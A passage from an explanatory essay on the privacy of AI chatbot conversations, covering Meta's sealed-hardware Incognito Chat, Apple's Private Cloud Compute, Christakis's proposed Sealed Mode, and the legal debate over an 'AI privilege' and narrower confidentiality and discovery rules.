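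The greatest danger is that a true warning scares people away from help. Governments obtain very few users' chats from OpenAI, but someone who sees a warning about police while asking about chest pain or a violent partner could easily overestimate the risk and close the app. Health chats matter in some injury claims and custody disputes, but showing that warning to everyone who asks a medical question would probably frighten many more people than it protected. Providers would do better to show the warning only in chats about disputes or possible crimes, and to include a link to free legal advice.

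Clearer notices have support even from people who disagree about the law. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, wants regulators to require plain-language disclosures about retention, sharing and police access. Christakis doesn't think warnings are enough on their own but still recommends a standard notice in the interface about human review.

A notice is cheap to build, though a provider that shows one may lose users to a rival that doesn't. The notice wouldn't help people who have already told a chatbot their story, and it would do little for those who understand the risk but can't afford a lawyer or therapist.

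### How a chatbot can answer a message its provider cannot read

WhatsApp protects messages between people with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys to read them. This doesn't work for a large chatbot. The model needs readable text to produce an answer and far more computing power than a phone has, so the text must be readable somewhere in the provider's data centre.

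Engineers can confine the processing of chats to a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the chips isolate from the rest. Software inside it can work on readable text, but the design prevents the rest of the server and the company's administrators from accessing that text.

In May 2026, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced a mode called Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Until then, anyone who called up Meta AI inside WhatsApp sent Meta a readable message, even though Meta couldn't read the user's messages to friends. The new mode runs on a system that Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes, and which the company first used to summarise messages and suggest wording. It works as follows:

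1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without revealing whose.
2. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can see the phone's internet address but not the message. Meta receives the encrypted message but not the address.
3. The phone asks the sealed hardware to prove which software it is running. The hardware returns a signed measurement of the software, and the phone compares it with a log that a third party holds. If they don't match, the phone sends nothing.
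4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the sealed hardware have.
5. The sealed hardware decrypts the question, and the model inside writes an answer.
6. The hardware encrypts the answer, returns it to the phone and clears the text from its memory without saving it to a disk.

Without the third step, called remote attestation, Meta could publish a program that erases chats and secretly run another that copies them.

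Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests from its AI features. The phone sends the request to servers built on Apple's chips. The servers use the data only to produce the answer and do not keep it. Christakis reports that Apple designed the servers so that its staff cannot access the data, and that outside researchers can check the software.

### How far to trust the seal

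Users still have to trust several companies, but they no longer have to rely on a privacy policy alone. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes two outside audits of Meta's system. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One of the eight could have let a malicious program controlling the server read the protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before release. NCC Group reviewed the message-summarising service for 115 person-days and confirmed from the source code that the service kept no messages. NCC Group also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together.

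These audits are good evidence that the system is real, but both predate Incognito Chat, and NCC Group examined a different feature. Meta, which owns the building the servers are in, acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of hardware protection and that someone with physical access to a server might defeat it. One of its defences is to stop anyone from directing a particular user's messages to a particular server, so a spy would have to compromise the whole system to be sure of reading one person's chats.

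The worker faces little danger from an attack like this, because an employer's lawyers get evidence through document requests, not by breaking into data centres. They would gain nothing from asking Meta for the chat, since Meta never had it in readable form.

The name may cause confusion, though, because Anthropic also calls its temporary mode incognito but receives those chats in readable form. A user who moves from one product to the other could reasonably expect the same protection.

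### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposed a broader set of protections two months before Meta's announcement. Under his Sealed Mode, a provider would offer a separate, clearly labelled place for sensitive conversations, starting with health. It would have six protections:

- The provider would not train on the chats, apart from narrow safety exceptions.
- The chatbot could remember details such as allergies and medications if the user agreed, but only within the sealed area. The user could view and delete them.
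- The provider would show no advertisements there and would not use the chats to choose advertisements elsewhere.
- The provider would delete chats quickly by default, after a short period for security checks.
- Staff would not read random samples. They could open a chat only in exceptional cases, under written criteria that an auditor could check.
- The provider would limit and log each person's access, and independent reviewers would examine the logs.

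His later paper with Swire replaces access controls with encryption and similar technical protection as the sixth element. Access controls restrain curious employees, but in a lawsuit a court can still order the provider to hand over a health profile it can read. To keep the profile from a court, the provider would need to be unable to read it.

Incognito Chat has stricter limits on memory than Sealed Mode and keeps nothing once the user leaves the chat. This makes it much less useful for managing a long illness, because the chatbot's advice may be safer when it can draw on earlier symptoms. Christakis and Swire think a future version might store memories on the user's device, where Meta couldn't get them but anyone who searched the phone could.

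Christakis suggests that a sealed health area could refuse questions about other subjects, so that people don't use it to hide crimes. It would therefore exclude the worker with the payroll files. He thinks the idea could extend to legal questions, but a provider might worry about sealing questions about whether something was a crime.

### The user's own copy, and the user's own memory

In most of the criminal cases described earlier, police got chats from a phone or computer, not from the provider. Incognito Chat helps here too, because the conversation disappears when the user leaves it. But a person who wants to keep good advice will take a screenshot or paste the answer into a note, and that copy is as easy to find as any other file.

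Meta's plans for proving that the system works could create another record of users' activity. In 2025 the company said that users would be able to get an in-app log of their requests and the data they had shared. If a log like this covered Incognito Chat, it would help researchers check Meta's claims, but also help a detective who had the user's phone.

| Who could learn what a chat said a week later? | Ordinary ChatGPT chat | ChatGPT temporary chat | Meta's Incognito Chat |
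|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's authorised staff | Yes | Yes | No, if the sealed hardware works |
| Police with a warrant for the provider's records | Yes | Yes | No, if the sealed hardware works |
| Someone searching the user's phone | Yes | Probably only if the user saved a copy | Probably only if the user saved a copy |
| A lawyer questioning the user under oath | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row could matter in a civil lawsuit, where the employer's lawyers could ask the worker under oath whether they had discussed the files with anyone or anything. A worker who remembered the chat would have to describe it or lie, unless some legal protection applied.

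Disappearing chats can also create legal trouble, because people who expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. In 2023 a federal judge in California sanctioned Google for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically during a lawsuit over its app store. A person who had always used a disappearing mode would be in a better position than one who switched to it after getting a lawyer's letter.

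Some information also leaves the sealed hardware by design. If the chatbot searches the web, it sends the query to a search engine. Meta promises not to link the query to the user's identity and lets users turn searching off, but a query with a small company's name and "stolen payroll files" could still be revealing. A user who reports a bad answer also sends that exchange to Meta in readable form.

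### When nobody can intervene

If Darren Zhou had typed his threats to murder his former girlfriend into Meta's Incognito Chat instead of ChatGPT, nobody at the company could have read them, so nobody there could have alerted the FBI.

Some safety measures would still work. Christakis and Swire explain that Meta runs its safety software inside the sealed hardware. The model can refuse to help with a bomb, direct a suicidal person to a crisis line, or temporarily stop answering someone who keeps trying to get around its rules. Meta chooses when these measures apply but can't see when they are triggered. The measures can't protect a third person from someone who has already decided to harm them.

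Reading chats doesn't guarantee a rescue either. OpenAI banned the alleged Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the shooting but did not tell the Canadian authorities. In Zhou's case, the woman had received anonymous messages, so the police might have found him another way. Swire has long argued that encryption hinders investigators less than they claim, because they can now get location records, cloud backups, contact lists and much else. That argument applies better to solving crimes than to preventing them, since police rarely collect those records on a person nobody has reported.

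Providers may also like sealed hardware out of self-interest, because a company that can't read chats has much less to disclose if it is sued. Families who sue AI companies after a killing or suicide often argue that the company knew about the danger, and a company that monitors chats closely creates evidence for that argument. Christakis and Swire expect courts to look instead at how the company designed the model and its safety software.

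A compromise would let the sealed hardware release a chat to human reviewers when its software detected a grave threat. Christakis's original Sealed Mode allows for such exceptional referrals. But the provider could then no longer promise that nobody else can read the conversation. The software would sometimes mistake fiction or angry venting for a threat and release it, and once this mechanism existed, governments could ask for more triggers.

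An optional mode would keep less evidence from investigators than a universal one, but it would also protect fewer people. Zhou and the Missouri student who damaged the cars both confessed to an ordinary chatbot, which suggests that many dangerous people don't look for the most private tool. Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages on 8 May 2026, days before it announced Incognito Chat, and said that very few people had turned the encryption on. Some outside observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

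Truth on the Market's *The Blind Spot Is the Point* argues that Meta was right to accept limits on human review and the loss of ad-targeting data, and that every provider should do the same. Other providers might hesitate because they would lose data for advertising and training. Sealed hardware would also do little for people who rely on chatbot memory or never find the setting.

### A privilege for chatbots?

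On 5 June 2025, three weeks after a judge ordered OpenAI to stop erasing deleted chats, Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege". He wrote on X that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor".

Unlike technology, a privilege could protect the copy of the chat on the worker's phone and let the worker decline to answer questions about the chat under oath. It would not keep the police from taking the phone. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by law professors Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler, points out that a valid warrant allows officers to seize even privileged material. A court can then have someone outside the investigation remove the privileged parts. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York rejected a defendant's attempt to use privilege to block a warrant for his chatbot conversations.

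Arizona came closest to trying Altman's idea. The one-sentence operative text of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if seeking the same advice from a human professional would have been privileged. Its sponsor, the Republican lawyer Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get good medical or legal advice only if they can describe everything, including what they did wrong (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). He wanted to leave the details to the courts.

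The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February 2026, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held it on 11 March without a vote, and BillTrack50 (2026), a private bill-tracking service, lists it as dead from 14 June.

The bill would have helped the worker, who was asking what a client might ask a lawyer. But it would also have given the tyre salesman an argument for hiding his question about recovering a deleted email. Privilege has an exception for people who seek advice to commit a crime or fraud, so his former employer might have defeated that argument, but only after more litigation.

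Other gaps would have been harder to fill. Arizona protects confessions to clergy and conversations with therapists, and a judge would have had to decide when a chat about guilt resembled either one. The bill would not have stopped providers from reading chats or training on them. Federal courts use their own privilege rules in criminal cases, so an Arizona law would not have helped a defendant like Heppner.

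### The case against

Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, argues that privilege protects relationships rather than functions. A lawyer or therapist has a duty to keep a client's secrets and can lose their licence for breaking it. A chatbot has no licence, and the provider can change its promises. Robbins writes that nobody proposes a "calculator privilege" just because a calculator does some of an accountant's work. Courts can also demand private diaries, which can be as intimate as any chat.

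He also fears that people would shield evidence by running it through a chatbot. That shouldn't work for existing documents, because giving one to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged either. It would be harder to deal with a company whose managers held all their awkward discussions with a chatbot and called them requests for legal advice.

Robbins's best argument is that a privilege for AI chats might exclude a lot of evidence without making people much more candid. The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy partly because there was good reason to think that patients would not speak freely without it. Chatbot users, however, already speak freely, often while doubting that their chats are private.

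The fairness argument doesn't depend on candour, however. People who can pay a lawyer can discuss what they did in a protected conversation, while those who can't are left with an unprotected chat log. In Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn’t Be* (2026), a lawyer with more than 30 years in small practice says she wants her clients to use AI and asks why courts can't simply recognise a privilege for it.

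Roth and Wexler think courts can protect some of these people without a new privilege. Existing law covers a client's conversation with an interpreter or accountant when the client needs that help to get advice from a lawyer. They say Robbins and other commentators have missed that this protection applies whether the client or the lawyer chose the helper. It might therefore extend to a client who used a chatbot to organise the facts before meeting an overworked public defender.

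This change is more modest than Altman's and easier for a judge to make, but it requires a lawyer to be involved. A person without one would have to rely on work product protection. The worker had no lawyer and was not yet preparing for a lawsuit, so neither doctrine would help much.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* argues that it's hard to justify keeping chats from a court while the provider studies them for advertising or training. A credible privilege might therefore apply only where the law forbids the provider to use the chats or the technology prevents it. Sealed hardware could then support a legal claim to confidentiality, as well as leave the provider with less to hand over.

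### Narrower protections

Robbins would rather have legislatures write confidentiality rules for particular uses, such as mental-health support and help after a sexual assault. These rules would limit what providers collect and how long they keep it, require independent audits, and let a judge allow access in an emergency or a serious case. They would protect people from advertisers and curious staff, and deleting data sooner would leave less for anyone else to find. Providers would have less data to use, and some chats could still end up in court.

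A firm rule requiring a warrant for AI chats would restrain the police. Briefly's *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* calls on AI companies to insist on warrants, and the People-First Chatbot Act would put a similar limit on the government. The Stored Communications Act probably requires a warrant for chats already, so the rule would mainly make that protection more certain, especially if lawmakers also restricted searches for everyone who typed a particular prompt. It would not help people who hand an officer their unlocked phone, or anyone facing a private opponent in a lawsuit.

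Limits on discovery would help in civil cases. A judge could read disputed chats privately, release only the passages that bear on the case, and forbid the other side to publish them. Judges can do all of this now, but a rule that made it routine for chatbot conversations would spare people from having to ask. Such a rule might have kept some of R.K.C.'s intimate conversations out of the public record when he sued the social media companies. It would also take up judges' time, because a long chat history could contain thousands of messages.

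The worker would gain little from such a rule. The message about the payroll files is short, concerns the dispute, and suggests what the worker knew. A judge who read it privately would probably give it to the employer, because discovery is meant to find this kind of evidence.
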